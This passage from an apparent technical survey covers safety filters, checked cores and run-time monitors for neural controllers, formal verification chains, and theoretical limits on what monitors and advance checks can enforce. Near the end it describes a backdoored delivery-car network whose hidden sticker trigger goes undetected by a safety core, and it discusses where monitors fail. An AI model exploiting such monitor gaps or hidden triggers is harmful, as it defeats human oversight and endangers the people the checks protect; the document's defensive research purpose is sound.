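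A network trained without the filter may keep outputting actions that the filter does not allow. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how much this reduces performance. It also reports the same network's performance with and without its filter, which the 2019 table omits. A small simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. At every step, the filter searched for a safe 20-step plan and changed the network's command as little as possible. The highest possible score was 250.

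| How the network trained | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 200 | 222 |
| Without the filter, with a penalty for breaking limits | 210 | 222 |
| With the filter, with a small penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 |
| With the filter, with a penalty ten times as large | 211 | 211 |

Adding the filter after training lowered the score by about 10 per cent. Training with the filter recovered more than half of this loss. Some of the remaining loss was unavoidable, because the permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure of eight, so no drone could follow the path exactly without breaking the rules. The scores also varied by about 14 points or more between runs, so the small differences in the table are weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

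Training the network with the filter raised its score on a real drone from 264 to 316 out of a possible 375. A network trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking limits scored 312, so a good penalty achieved most of the improvement.

The benefit was much larger in a contest between robots. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two simulated four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots trained with a filter won 76.5 per cent of their games. Robots trained by four other methods won between 37 and 56 per cent, and between 40 and 54 per cent when the same filter was added after training.

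In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training reduced the best of the four rival methods' win rate from 68 per cent to 46 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain that these networks repeatedly output unsafe actions, so the filter had to intervene often. Even the robots that had trained with the filter broke a rule in 10 per cent of games. The filter is itself a neural network without a proof, so the experiment is good evidence about training with a filter but does not test a checked core.

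Two other papers support the same conclusion. In *FAITH* (2026), performance fell when the network trained without the filter, because the network didn't adapt to the filter's corrections. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studies controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next command. Removing the filter shortened the average wait on all three tasks (from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on cart-pole), so the controllers had to communicate more often.

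Filters can also speed up learning, as Alshiekh and colleagues found with shields. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. With a filter that simulated the car's path to a safe stop, the car never touched the wall, learned in fewer steps and finished with a higher score than a car without one. The filter sped up learning less in a task where the shortest route seldom passed near a wall. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a controller for a drifting car also learned faster with a filter and needed fewer corrections as training went on. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shielded agent quickly learned to avoid an opponent, which an unshielded agent never learned to do.

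Fewer steps don't always mean less computing. Each training step for the simulated drone took about five times as long with the filter.

### Dependence on the filter

The drone's score of 31 without its filter shows how dependent a network can become on the filter. This does no harm while the filter works, but such a network is no backup if the filter fails or an operator switches it off.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to find out how common the problem is, and reported the results in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They had noticed that many published comparisons of safe training methods were unfair, for instance because researchers had tuned only their own method or reported only one run. When they corrected for these flaws, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Their study therefore used ten random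 starts for each of 88 set-ups, and tested every agent with and without its filter.

They found that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, partly by chance. On a pendulum task, agents that had simply trained with the filter on succeeded in almost every test, with or without it. On a two-dimensional spacecraft-docking task, agents trained with a simulated fallback docked in 92 per cent of tests with the filter and 34 per cent without it.

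The type of core mattered. With a region computed in advance, the docking rates were 85 per cent with the filter and 83 per cent without it. Hamilton and colleagues think that cores which switch to a fallback at the last moment are better for training than filters which adjust commands earlier, because they let the agent explore more. The experiment also supports training with the core on, since agents trained without it docked in only 60 per cent of tests when it was added afterwards.

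Penalising agents when the filter intervenes usually makes them less dependent on it. With a small penalty, agents in a three-dimensional docking task succeeded in 89 per cent of tests with the filter and 92 per cent without it. In two dimensions with the simulated fallback, the penalty narrowed the gap to 73 per cent with the filter and 46 per cent without it, but it also lowered success with the filter. Teaching the agent to copy the filter's corrections worked badly with PPO, the learning algorithm used for all the docking results above. Pendulum agents trained this way lasted on average only 65 of 200 steps without the filter. Docking agents trained this way with the precomputed region never docked, which agrees with Phan and colleagues' finding that a network shouldn't learn from a cautious controller's actions.

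The right penalty size depends on the task. On the simulated drone, the larger penalty raised the score without the filter from 31 to 211 and lowered the score with the filter by only 3 points. Multiplying that penalty by ten lowered the score with the filter to 202, barely above that of a network never trained with the filter. Even then, the drone broke its limits whenever it flew without the filter.

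## What has to be proved, and what has to be assumed?

A safety proof for a checked core is about a mathematical model, so it applies to a real machine only if the specification describes what people want to prevent, the environment model fits the world, the processor runs the program that the engineers proved correct, and the sensors report the true state. Engineers can prove some of these conditions and check others while the machine runs, but they have to assume the rest.

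### Checking the model while the machine runs

Every model of a physical system differs from the real system in some way. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, deal with this by deriving a monitor from the safety proof. At each step, the monitor checks whether the proof still applies to the machine.

Their example is a water tank that holds at most m litres. A controller measures the current volume x and sets the flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The volume then changes at the rate f until the controller acts again, at most ε seconds later. The model permits any flow with

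−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The highest permitted flow would exactly fill the tank if it lasted the full ε seconds. A theorem prover can show that a tank following this model never overflows.

The method then turns the model into two tests, which *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) calls the controller monitor and the model monitor. Suppose the 100-litre tank contains 98 litres and its controller acts every four seconds. The controller monitor accepts flows of up to 0.5 litres per second and rejects 0.8. If the controller chooses 0.5 but the tank gains three litres in the next four seconds, the model monitor raises an alarm, because the model allows a gain of only two. The cause may be a stuck valve, but whatever it is, the safety proof no longer covers this tank.

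The prover also proves that the tests are sufficient, so engineers don't have to rely on their own judgement about what to monitor. But the monitor only gets data when the sensors take a reading. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a guarantee is impossible if the real system can differ from the model without limit. If there is a known limit, the fallback can start early enough to be provably safe. Otherwise, the monitor can still detect a deviation at the next reading, but the fallback can at most reduce the damage.

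### From the model to machine code

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the proof down to the instructions the processor carries out. Its example is a small wheeled robot that must not hit obstacles. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, V the top speed and ε the longest time between two decisions. The robot may drive at any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, and otherwise it must stop. With a top speed of 25 cm/s and a longest delay of 0.22 seconds, it must stop when the obstacle is closer than 5.5 cm.

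VeriPhy builds the robot's software in four steps:

1. Prove that the model is safe for unlimited time.
2. Use ModelPlex to generate a program that runs the unverified controller, checks each of its choices, replaces any that fail with the fallback (here, stopping), and compares each new measurement with the model.
3. Replace the exact real numbers in the proof, which a processor can't store, with pairs of 32-bit integers that enclose the true value. A comparison can then come out as true, false or unknown. The program treats "unknown" as a failed check, so rounding can cause a needless stop but never an unsafe action.
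4. Translate the program into machine code with CakeML, a compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the original program.

Each step has its own proof, and together they show that the machine code inherits the safety of the model. They still leave some links in the chain unproved:

| Link | Status in VeriPhy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Assumed | It may leave out some kinds of harm |
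| Environment model | Checked at run time | The check detects a problem but can't correct it |
| Monitor and switching logic | Proved | The proof tools could contain errors |
| Fallback | Proved | The proof holds only while the model fits |
| Compiled code | Proved | The program can run out of memory and stop |
| Timing | Checked at run time | A late decision puts the robot outside the proof |
| Sensors and motors | Assumed | A wrong reading can make an unsafe action pass |
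| Separation from the unverified controller | Assumed | Faulty software could overwrite the core's memory |

The proof tools are less worrying than the other assumptions. Their essential parts are about 12,000 lines of well-tested code, and Bohrer and colleagues used a second, verified program to recheck the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

No proof can settle whether the specification is right. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, checking that engineers built the system right, from validation, checking that they built the right system. A formal proof is a form of verification. Validation is fairly easy for a robot that must not hit things. It is harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, an example from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues for mathematical safety guarantees for advanced AI. Whether advice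 is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

In the trials, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. One controller was deliberately faulty and sped up to the maximum near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The monitors also detected obstacles that moved towards the robot and large disturbances in the sensor readings, both of which violate the model. In such cases the verified program stops and hands control to ordinary code, which can try to recover but has not been verified.

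### Verifying a learned certificate during operation

Many safety proofs rely on a certificate, a function of the state whose properties imply that the system stays safe. The barrier functions used in safety filters are certificates. For some machines, nobody can find a suitable function by hand, so researchers train a neural network to serve as one. The trained certificate may be wrong, and verifying it over the whole state space has the same scaling problem as verifying a controller.

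Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify only the part of the certificate that matters at the moment. At each step, their monitor does the following:

1. Calculate all the states that the machine could reach within a fixed time, using any command that it can physically carry out.
2. If none of these states is unsafe, continue.
3. Otherwise, find the certificate's boundary between the current state and the unsafe one, and verify the certificate around that point. The certificate network is linear within small regions, so this only requires solving sets of linear inequalities.
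4. If the certificate fails, raise a warning and trigger the fallback.

The machine keeps moving while the monitor runs its check. If the fallback needs h seconds and the machine takes a measurement every ε seconds, the monitor must look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish the check within ε seconds.

The method's test case was a simulated spacecraft approaching another. A conventional verifier needed 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight neurons and gave no answer within two hours for one with eight layers of sixteen. The run-time monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, even with a 20-second look-ahead, well within the 100 milliseconds between spacecraft commands.

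The monitor needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. A successful check covers only the next few seconds, so the engineers can't know before launch whether the spacecraft will complete its approach without triggering the fallback. The result also depends on how far ahead the monitor checks. For one certificate that the conventional verifier had shown to be wrong, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. Some of the extra warnings may have been unnecessary, because a certificate can be wrong in places that the spacecraft never reaches. Henzinger and colleagues also caution that the fallback may not react in time if the spacecraft is already close to the boundary.

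### When the sensors are wrong

A monitor that has been proved correct can still allow a crash if its position data is wrong. The car in the Simplex example needs v²/16 metres to stop from a speed of v. If its sensor always overstates the distance to the wall by 5 metres, the monitor still works exactly as proved, but it lets the network drive until the car is 5 metres too close to stop. The car then brakes fully and hits the wall at about 32 km/h.

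Checking the measurements against the model catches only some errors. The model monitor in Bohrer and colleagues' robot rejects a distance reading that is shorter than the model allows, but accepts one that is too long. If the error has a known limit, engineers can subtract that limit from every reading. The robot's distance sensor was accurate to within 3 cm, and the researchers kept a margin of about that size.

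No such limit is available when a neural network interprets the sensor data. The network may misplace a pedestrian by half a metre or miss the pedestrian altogether. Zheng and colleagues note that such errors carry over into the symbolic description of the scene that later safety checks rely on. They recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its confidence is low, so that a monitor can respond.

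Perception Simplex applies the Simplex idea to this problem. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe how it works before extending it. A neural network drives the car, while a simple conventional algorithm looks for obstacles in the data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Geometry shows which obstacles the algorithm is certain to find. An obstacle at distance x needs a height of at least

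y = kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. To take invented numbers, if k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the algorithm will find anything taller than 0.7 metres within 50 metres. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 28 m/s, so the detection limit also sets a speed limit. (In practice the limit would be lower, because the car also needs time to react.) If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the network has missed, the car brakes to a halt.

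This design guarantees only that the car will stop for an obstacle. It can't identify the obstacle or steer around it. It has no information about lanes, so it brakes for objects beside the road.

Synergistic Simplex reduces this conservatism by letting the safety layer use the network's lane markings. The car then brakes fully only for obstacles in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues say that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverifiable outputs like these, but argue that an exception is justified if the output is independent of the function the safety layer protects. A car with faulty lane detection is already dangerous because it could drift into oncoming traffic, so correct lane detection is as basic an assumption as working brakes.

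They prove that the car remains safe if only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails too, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault alone leads to a dangerous action, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of a dangerous action is

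- f₁ with Perception Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer.

If all three probabilities were one half, the results would be 50, 62.5 and 75 per cent.

The simulated tests put a parked obstacle on the road and made the network behave as if the obstacle wasn't there. Each design had ten runs in each situation.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
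|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane. The network alone took 10.5 seconds to drive that route, and Synergistic Simplex took 15.1 seconds in the runs it finished. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's location to the driving software and let it plan a new route before forcing a stop. The car completed 29 of 39 routes this way, even though the obstacle was in its own lane.

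The improvement is large for such a small test, but the proof assumes that the sensors work and that all obstacles are stationary, though it still holds if an obstacle is moving away. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. In the test, a single network produced both the lane markings and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or heavy rain might well affect both.

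### When the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how quickly model errors can weaken a guarantee. Suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the model is wrong with a probability of at most e at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the chance of no error is 99 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 10,000. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. To keep that chance at 99 per cent for that long, the error rate would have to be about one in a million.

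The formula gives a lower bound, and the true probability of staying safe may be much higher. Many model errors are harmless. For example, a car that brakes slightly better than predicted will still stop in time. Errors also tend to cluster. If the average error rate is one in 10,000 because one journey in 10,000 takes place on ice, where the model is always wrong, the other 9,999 journeys have no errors. But such a low rate would be difficult to measure in advance, especially for conditions that nobody has thought of.

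One solution is for the model to include a range of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for people, whom no model could predict accurately. The proof then has to hold for every behaviour in that range. If the range is too narrow, the proof won't cover some real behaviour, and if it is too wide, the core will block almost everything.

Run-time monitoring has a similar trade-off. Lin and colleagues found that a vehicle has difficulty always satisfying a monitor derived from a proof, because small disturbances violate the proof's conditions. If each violation triggers a cautious fallback, the vehicle keeps slowing down unnecessarily. They added a second monitor, which calculates where the vehicle could be in the near future and checks for collisions. The fallback takes over only if this second check fails. While the vehicle passes the second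 check but fails the first, it has no guarantee beyond the near future.

This worked on a simulated racing car driven by a neural network. But Lin and colleagues used only the controller monitor and assumed that the model was accurate apart from small disturbances, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the model were badly wrong.

Some people object that the world is too complex to model well enough for a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true, and a precise-looking proof may well make people trust them too much.

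### When the fallback is not safe

The proof of the fallback usually relies on the same model as the rest of the core. If the model monitor raises an alarm because the brakes are weaker than expected, the proof that braking will stop the car in time no longer holds. The monitor is therefore least able to trigger a proven response when something unexpected has happened. Engineers can prove that the fallback works under a wider range of conditions than the main controller needs, but that range is still limited.

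Some systems also have no safe state. A robot on a factory floor can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, and a ventilator has to keep delivering breaths. Even a car that stops for an obstacle on a motorway may be hit from behind. Perception Simplex's guarantee would still hold in that case, because it covers only the car running into something itself.

Guarded machines can also interfere with one another, even if each has a correct proof. Suppose two cars are driving one behind the other at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². The core in the rear car takes half a second to react and assumes that the front car will never brake harder than 5 m/s², because human drivers seldom do. Under this assumption, a gap of 1.7 metres is enough. Then the front car's core detects an obstacle and brakes fully. The rear car now needs a gap of 10 metres, and if it has only 5, it will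 crash.

In this example, the front car's fallback is part of the rear car's environment, but the rear car's model doesn't include it. Zheng and colleagues recommend written contracts that state what each component assumes and what it provides in return. Engineers could use the same approach for separate machines, but all the manufacturers would have to agree on the contracts, and the guarantee would not cover a machine that didn't follow them.

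### What aviation standards accept

Aviation has a published standard for this type of design, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It sets out an architecture for run-time assurance, the aerospace term for a checked core. This is an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual process of showing in advance that each function meets the requirements. The standard covers functions that, as ASTM puts it, "have not been developed to traditional aerospace standards and processes", which would include most neural networks.

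The core's components, however, must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands, according to the AI Standards Hub. A core that prevents fatal accidents therefore has to meet much stricter requirements than one that prevents minor damage.

The standard doesn't amount to approval by a regulator. The earlier edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft and gave guidance on how applicants could provide evidence to the aviation authority. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explain the reasoning behind the revision, include staff from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, so regulators and manufacturers have at least taken part in the discussion.

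Simple arithmetic shows why such a standard is useful. If a network outputs a dangerous command once in 10,000 flight hours and the core fails to stop one in 100,000 of those commands, the combination just meets the limit for airliners of one in a billion per flight hour, which testing alone could not establish. However, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If both components use the same faulty sensor, the network may output a dangerous command just when the core can't recognise it.

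### Cheaper proofs and larger cores

The usual reason for keeping the checked core small is that proofs take a lot of work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. At that rate, engineers could verify a monitor and a simple fallback but seldom the software around them.

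AI could make proofs much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. A small, reliable program checks each proof and rejects it if it is invalid, and the model tries again. Automated verifiers often can't complete a proof without logical hints from programmers, most of whom have never learned the logic this requires. The Dafny developers have proposed a tool that uses language models to add these hints automatically.

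If proofs took less work, designers could prove several things they now assume. In VeriPhy, these might include the separation between the core and the unverified controller, the code that reads the sensors, and the recovery code that runs after the model fails. Designers could also use more capable fallbacks, which would make the system less conservative, and repeat the proofs whenever the core changes.

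A proof checker can't detect that a valid proof is about the wrong specification, and verified sensor software can still receive bad data through a dirty lens. As the verified core grows, people have more specifications to compare with what they actually want.

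## Which guarantees are missing even when every assumption holds?

If the environment model is exact, the sensors never err and the core contains no mistakes, the system stays within its limits for as long as it runs. It may still give away a secret, do something harmful that the specification doesn't mention, or never finish its task. Part of this gap comes from how engineers design checked cores, and part from a mathematical limit on what any monitor can enforce.

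### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved the basic result. It concerns monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule, as firewalls and operating systems do. Such a monitor has nothing to go on except the steps so far, so it can enforce a rule only under three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run on its own, because the monitor has no other runs to compare it with.
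2. Nothing that happens later can make up for a violation. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
3. Every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor would never reach the point of stopping the program.

Any rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so these monitors can't enforce anything else.

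Schneider illustrates the limit with an online seller. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything except providing the service. But it can't make the program provide the service, so a program that takes the money and then halts breaks no rule the monitor could enforce.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property such as "every customer eventually gets an answer" into a safety property, "every customer gets an answer within 60 seconds", because a breach is obvious after 60 seconds. Schneider's monitors still can't enforce the deadline, because they can only stop the program, and stopping it doesn't prevent a missed deadline. A core with a fallback controller can do more, because it can act as well as stop the program.

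The monitor's own intervention also has to comply with the rule it enforces, as Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) point out in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. A monitor that can only halt programs can't enforce a rule against halting. A core that could only switch off an aircraft's engines would have the same problem in flight.

### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies more powerful monitors, which can hold back a program's actions and add actions of their own. Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. This is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still arrive later. The monitor holds the payment, lets the program continue as if the payment had gone out, and releases both actions when the confirmation arrives. If the confirmation never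 arrives, the monitor never releases the payment, so the rule still holds.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes (the run up to some point) satisfy it. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as a rule that the program must eventually carry out an audit.

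Some reasonable rules are not renewal properties. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must close every resource it opens. A program can obey this rule even if it always opens the next resource before closing the previous one. Every resource is eventually closed, but after the first is opened, at least one is always open. A monitor that waited until none were open would hold back every request to open a resource forever.

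The monitor must also be able to hold the action back. It can't hold back an email if the program needs the reply, or an action whose effect depends on its timing, which includes most commands to machines. A car, for example, can't wait until the journey ends to carry out a steering command.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines which rules can be enforced on software agents that take irreversible actions. A gate that decides on each action before it happens, and never interferes with a run that obeys the rule, can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce Ray's example, the rule that a payment must be followed by a confirmation, because it can't take back a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment would also interfere with runs in which the confirmation would have come. Letting the gate substitute another action, as a shield does, doesn't allow it to enforce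 any additional rules.

### Why secrecy needs more than one run

Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicine, and its route must not reveal whether a patient has an infectious disease. If the robot takes the east corridor, a monitor can't determine from this alone whether the robot has revealed anything, because that depends on which corridor it would have taken if the patient had a different illness. Secrecy therefore fails Schneider's first condition. So does a rule that two loan applicants who differ only in religion must get the same decision.

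Running two copies of the program with different secrets and comparing them is not a general remedy. Hamlen and colleagues explain why, using the example of a program that must behave as if a certain secret file didn't exist. The two copies can do the same things at different speeds. When one falls behind, the monitor would have to pause the other, possibly without limit, to find out whether they differ in more than speed.

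Changing the program before it runs can solve the problem. In the example, the change removes the secret file from every directory listing the program requests. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it. Nobody has to work out whether the original program would have broken the rule.

Engineers can do the same for a neural network by keeping the secret out of its input. The hospital robot can't reveal a diagnosis it never receives, as long as nothing else in its input gives the diagnosis away. This doesn't work if the robot needs the diagnosis, for instance to take precautions against infection. The engineers could then enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as always taking the same corridor, but this would also block many harmless routes.

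### Checking a program before it runs

Full distillation relies on checking a program in advance instead of watching it. This has limits of its own, which Pérez-Acle (2026) describes in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. The programs can express any computation and run for any length of time. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for refusing them, and every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem covers three requirements:

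| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it is given | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes, at a cost of about T steps | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

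The proof for safety uses programs of the form "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". If the puzzle has no solution, the program searches forever and never opens the safe. Evidence that the program is safe would therefore also show that the search never ends. Alan Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no method can provide such evidence for every endless search.

One such program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared in November 2026.

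Even violations of confidentiality can't always be confirmed. If one copy of the program has published a line and the other hasn't, the second may have stopped, or it may just be slow. The response property is also hard to check, because an unanswered customer may still get an answer, and answering one customer doesn't show that the next will be answered.

A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a program searches the rulebook for evidence that it is safe and, if it finds any, takes the unsafe action of opening the safe. A correct rulebook can't contain such evidence, because the program would find it and act unsafely. The search therefore always fails and the program is safe, but the rulebook can't show that it is. In Pérez-Acle's examples, the program was less than 1,000 characters longer than the checker it was written to defeat.

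A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program. If one were, a program could run the checker on itself before the limit and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary programs seldom cause difficulty. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe programs, depending on program length, while a test of 128 steps missed none. Confidentiality was harder to test, and up to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs were wrongly refused however long the test. In the longest tests, all the wrongly refused programs published the same endless sequence at different speeds depending on the secret, which is the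 problem Hamlen and colleagues identified with running two copies.

Pérez-Acle also proves what a gatekeeper can still do. Let P be the set of programs that comply, O the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the programs it does admit. It meets its obligations without admitting anything forbidden if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A gatekeeper that achieves this and always reaches a decision exists exactly when some set A fits between O and P and an algorithm can decide which programs belong to A. For example, A could contain only programs that load a number and return it. These programs are easy to recognise by their form and satisfy all three requirements. Similarly, the Linux kernel admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe.

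The drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested every possible model with three to five states, using the crudest list, which admits only models that contain no forbidden operation. This list admitted 72 per cent of the safe models with three states and 47 per cent of those with five.

Full distillation into decision trees keeps the result within an easily checked set. A tree has no loops, so each decision takes a limited number of steps, and the theorem doesn't apply to the tree itself. The theorem does apply to distillation into unrestricted code, although individual programs may still have proofs, as the binary addition program of Michaud and colleagues does.

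The theorem doesn't limit a monitor that enforces safety, because the monitor doesn't have to classify the program. It lets the puzzle program run and blocks any attempt to open the safe. In this setting, a monitor can prevent every violation without interfering with any safe program, which no advance check can do. Blocking single actions doesn't solve the problem for confidentiality or response.

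### Safe but stuck

Two delivery robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass. Each core prevents its robot from coming within a metre of the other, and each fallback stops its robot. If both networks keep commanding forward motion, the robots stay stuck until someone moves them, even though every proof about them still holds.

A core that blocks only unsafe actions never interferes with a network whose actions are all safe. Once the core intervenes, however, the system is in a state that the network would not have reached by itself, and from then on the proof guarantees only safety.

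A simulated driving study shows how little a collision monitor can contribute to completing a task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) had a car pass a series of checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel ran out. They injected faulty commands that were safe at the time but endangered the mission, for instance by skipping a checkpoint. Each design had 108 runs:

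| Safety layer | Missions completed | Commands detected that would make the mission fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex design that guards against collisions | 44% | 0% |
| Monitor that also predicts whether the mission is still possible | 73% | 59% |

The result was similar in a smaller test with a trained network in control. The network completed 28 per cent of its missions alone, 25 per cent with the collision layer and 75 per cent with the mission monitor.

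The Simplex layer's specification covered only collisions, so the layer did not enforce "never enter a restricted area" or "never use so much fuel that the goal is out of reach". Both are safety properties, so Schneider's theorem does not explain the failure, and a better specification would have helped.

The mission monitor has no proof, and its success depends on what happens after it rejects a command. Tsai and Hariri found that the fallback had taken over in every unsuccessful run. It could only keep to its lane and slow down, which was often not enough to save the mission in dense traffic.

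With a more capable fallback, a core can guarantee some kinds of progress. Take a rover that must return to its charger before its battery runs out. Let b be the minutes of battery left, and let T(x) be the minutes that the fallback needs to drive to the charger from position x. The core allows the network's action only if the next state still satisfies

T(x) ≤ b.

If the rover has 40 minutes of battery left and is a 25-minute drive from the charger, the network can drive it directly away from the charger at the same speed for at most 7.5 minutes. The remaining battery life and the drive home are then both 32.5 minutes, so the fallback has to take over. Under the perfect model assumed here, the rover always gets home.

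This works only because the fallback can drive home without the network. To guarantee that the rover also collects a rock sample, engineers would need a verified fallback that can collect one. The more of the task they want to guarantee, the more the fallback has to be able to do. To guarantee all of it, they would need a verified controller for the whole task, and the network would only improve on that controller's performance.

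### What happens inside the safe set

The core doesn't influence which of the permitted actions the network chooses, and the proof neither explains these choices nor sets a minimum standard for them. This is why the artificial pancreas of Phan and colleagues has no guarantee against high blood sugar. The same limit applies to the monitor described in *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks a software agent's actions against formal rules. Its guarantee covers those actions but not the model's reasoning.

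The gap matters most if someone has tampered with the network. An attacker could train a delivery car's network to behave normally until it detects a particular sticker, and then to drive to the attacker's address. If the car obeys the traffic rules and hits nothing, the core doesn't intervene. The core limits the damage a hidden trigger can do, but it doesn't help anyone find it.

A distilled program is easier to examine. A solver can list all the states in which a decision tree chooses a certain action, including those with an odd combination of inputs. It can also search for two states that differ only in a secret but lead to different actions. If there are none, no decision depends directly on the secret.

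This search for triggers has two weaknesses. First, a trigger could remain in the separate network that processes the camera image for the tree. Second, if the sticker never appeared in the practice runs used for distillation, the tree probably won't contain the trigger. This makes the car safer, but examining the tree won't reveal that someone tampered with the original.

Engineers can also check a distilled program against requirements nobody had thought of when they built it. If a regulator bans drones from flying low over schools, a solver can determine whether the existing program complies and, if not, give an example of a violation. Farooq and Iqbal's analysis of drone trees shows that such questions need not be about safety.

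With a hybrid, engineers would add the new rule to the specification and compute a new core. This is arguably better for a simple safety rule, because the system complies whatever the network does, and nobody has to repair or retrain the network. But the engineers can't prove in advance how often the core will have to intervene, or whether the drone can still make its deliveries. Hamlen and colleagues similarly point out that an advance check of software finds a fault before the program starts, while a monitor may find it when the work is half done and difficult to undo.

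Defenders of the hybrid can reply that a proof about a distilled program also covers only the written specification and relies on an environment model for anything that happens in the world. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule achieves its purpose only if the engineers have identified every way of sending a message, however obscure. A fully verified program has the same problem. Nobody is likely to read the thousands of branches in a distilled tree looking for unexpected behaviour, so harmful behaviour that no requirement covers could go unnoticed there too.

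The reply is correct, but the two designs still differ. When someone thinks of a new question, they can analyse the distilled program but usually not the network. How useful this is depends on whether a distilled program exists, and none exists yet for large language models.

The table assumes a perfect model for all three designs.

| Guarantee | Network alone | Network with a checked core | Distilled program |
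|---|---|---|---|
| It never enters a forbidden state | Provable for some small networks | Provable whatever the size of the network | Provable if the program is simple enough |
| It finishes the task | Provable for some small networks over short times | Provable only for what the fallback can do alone | Provable in principle |
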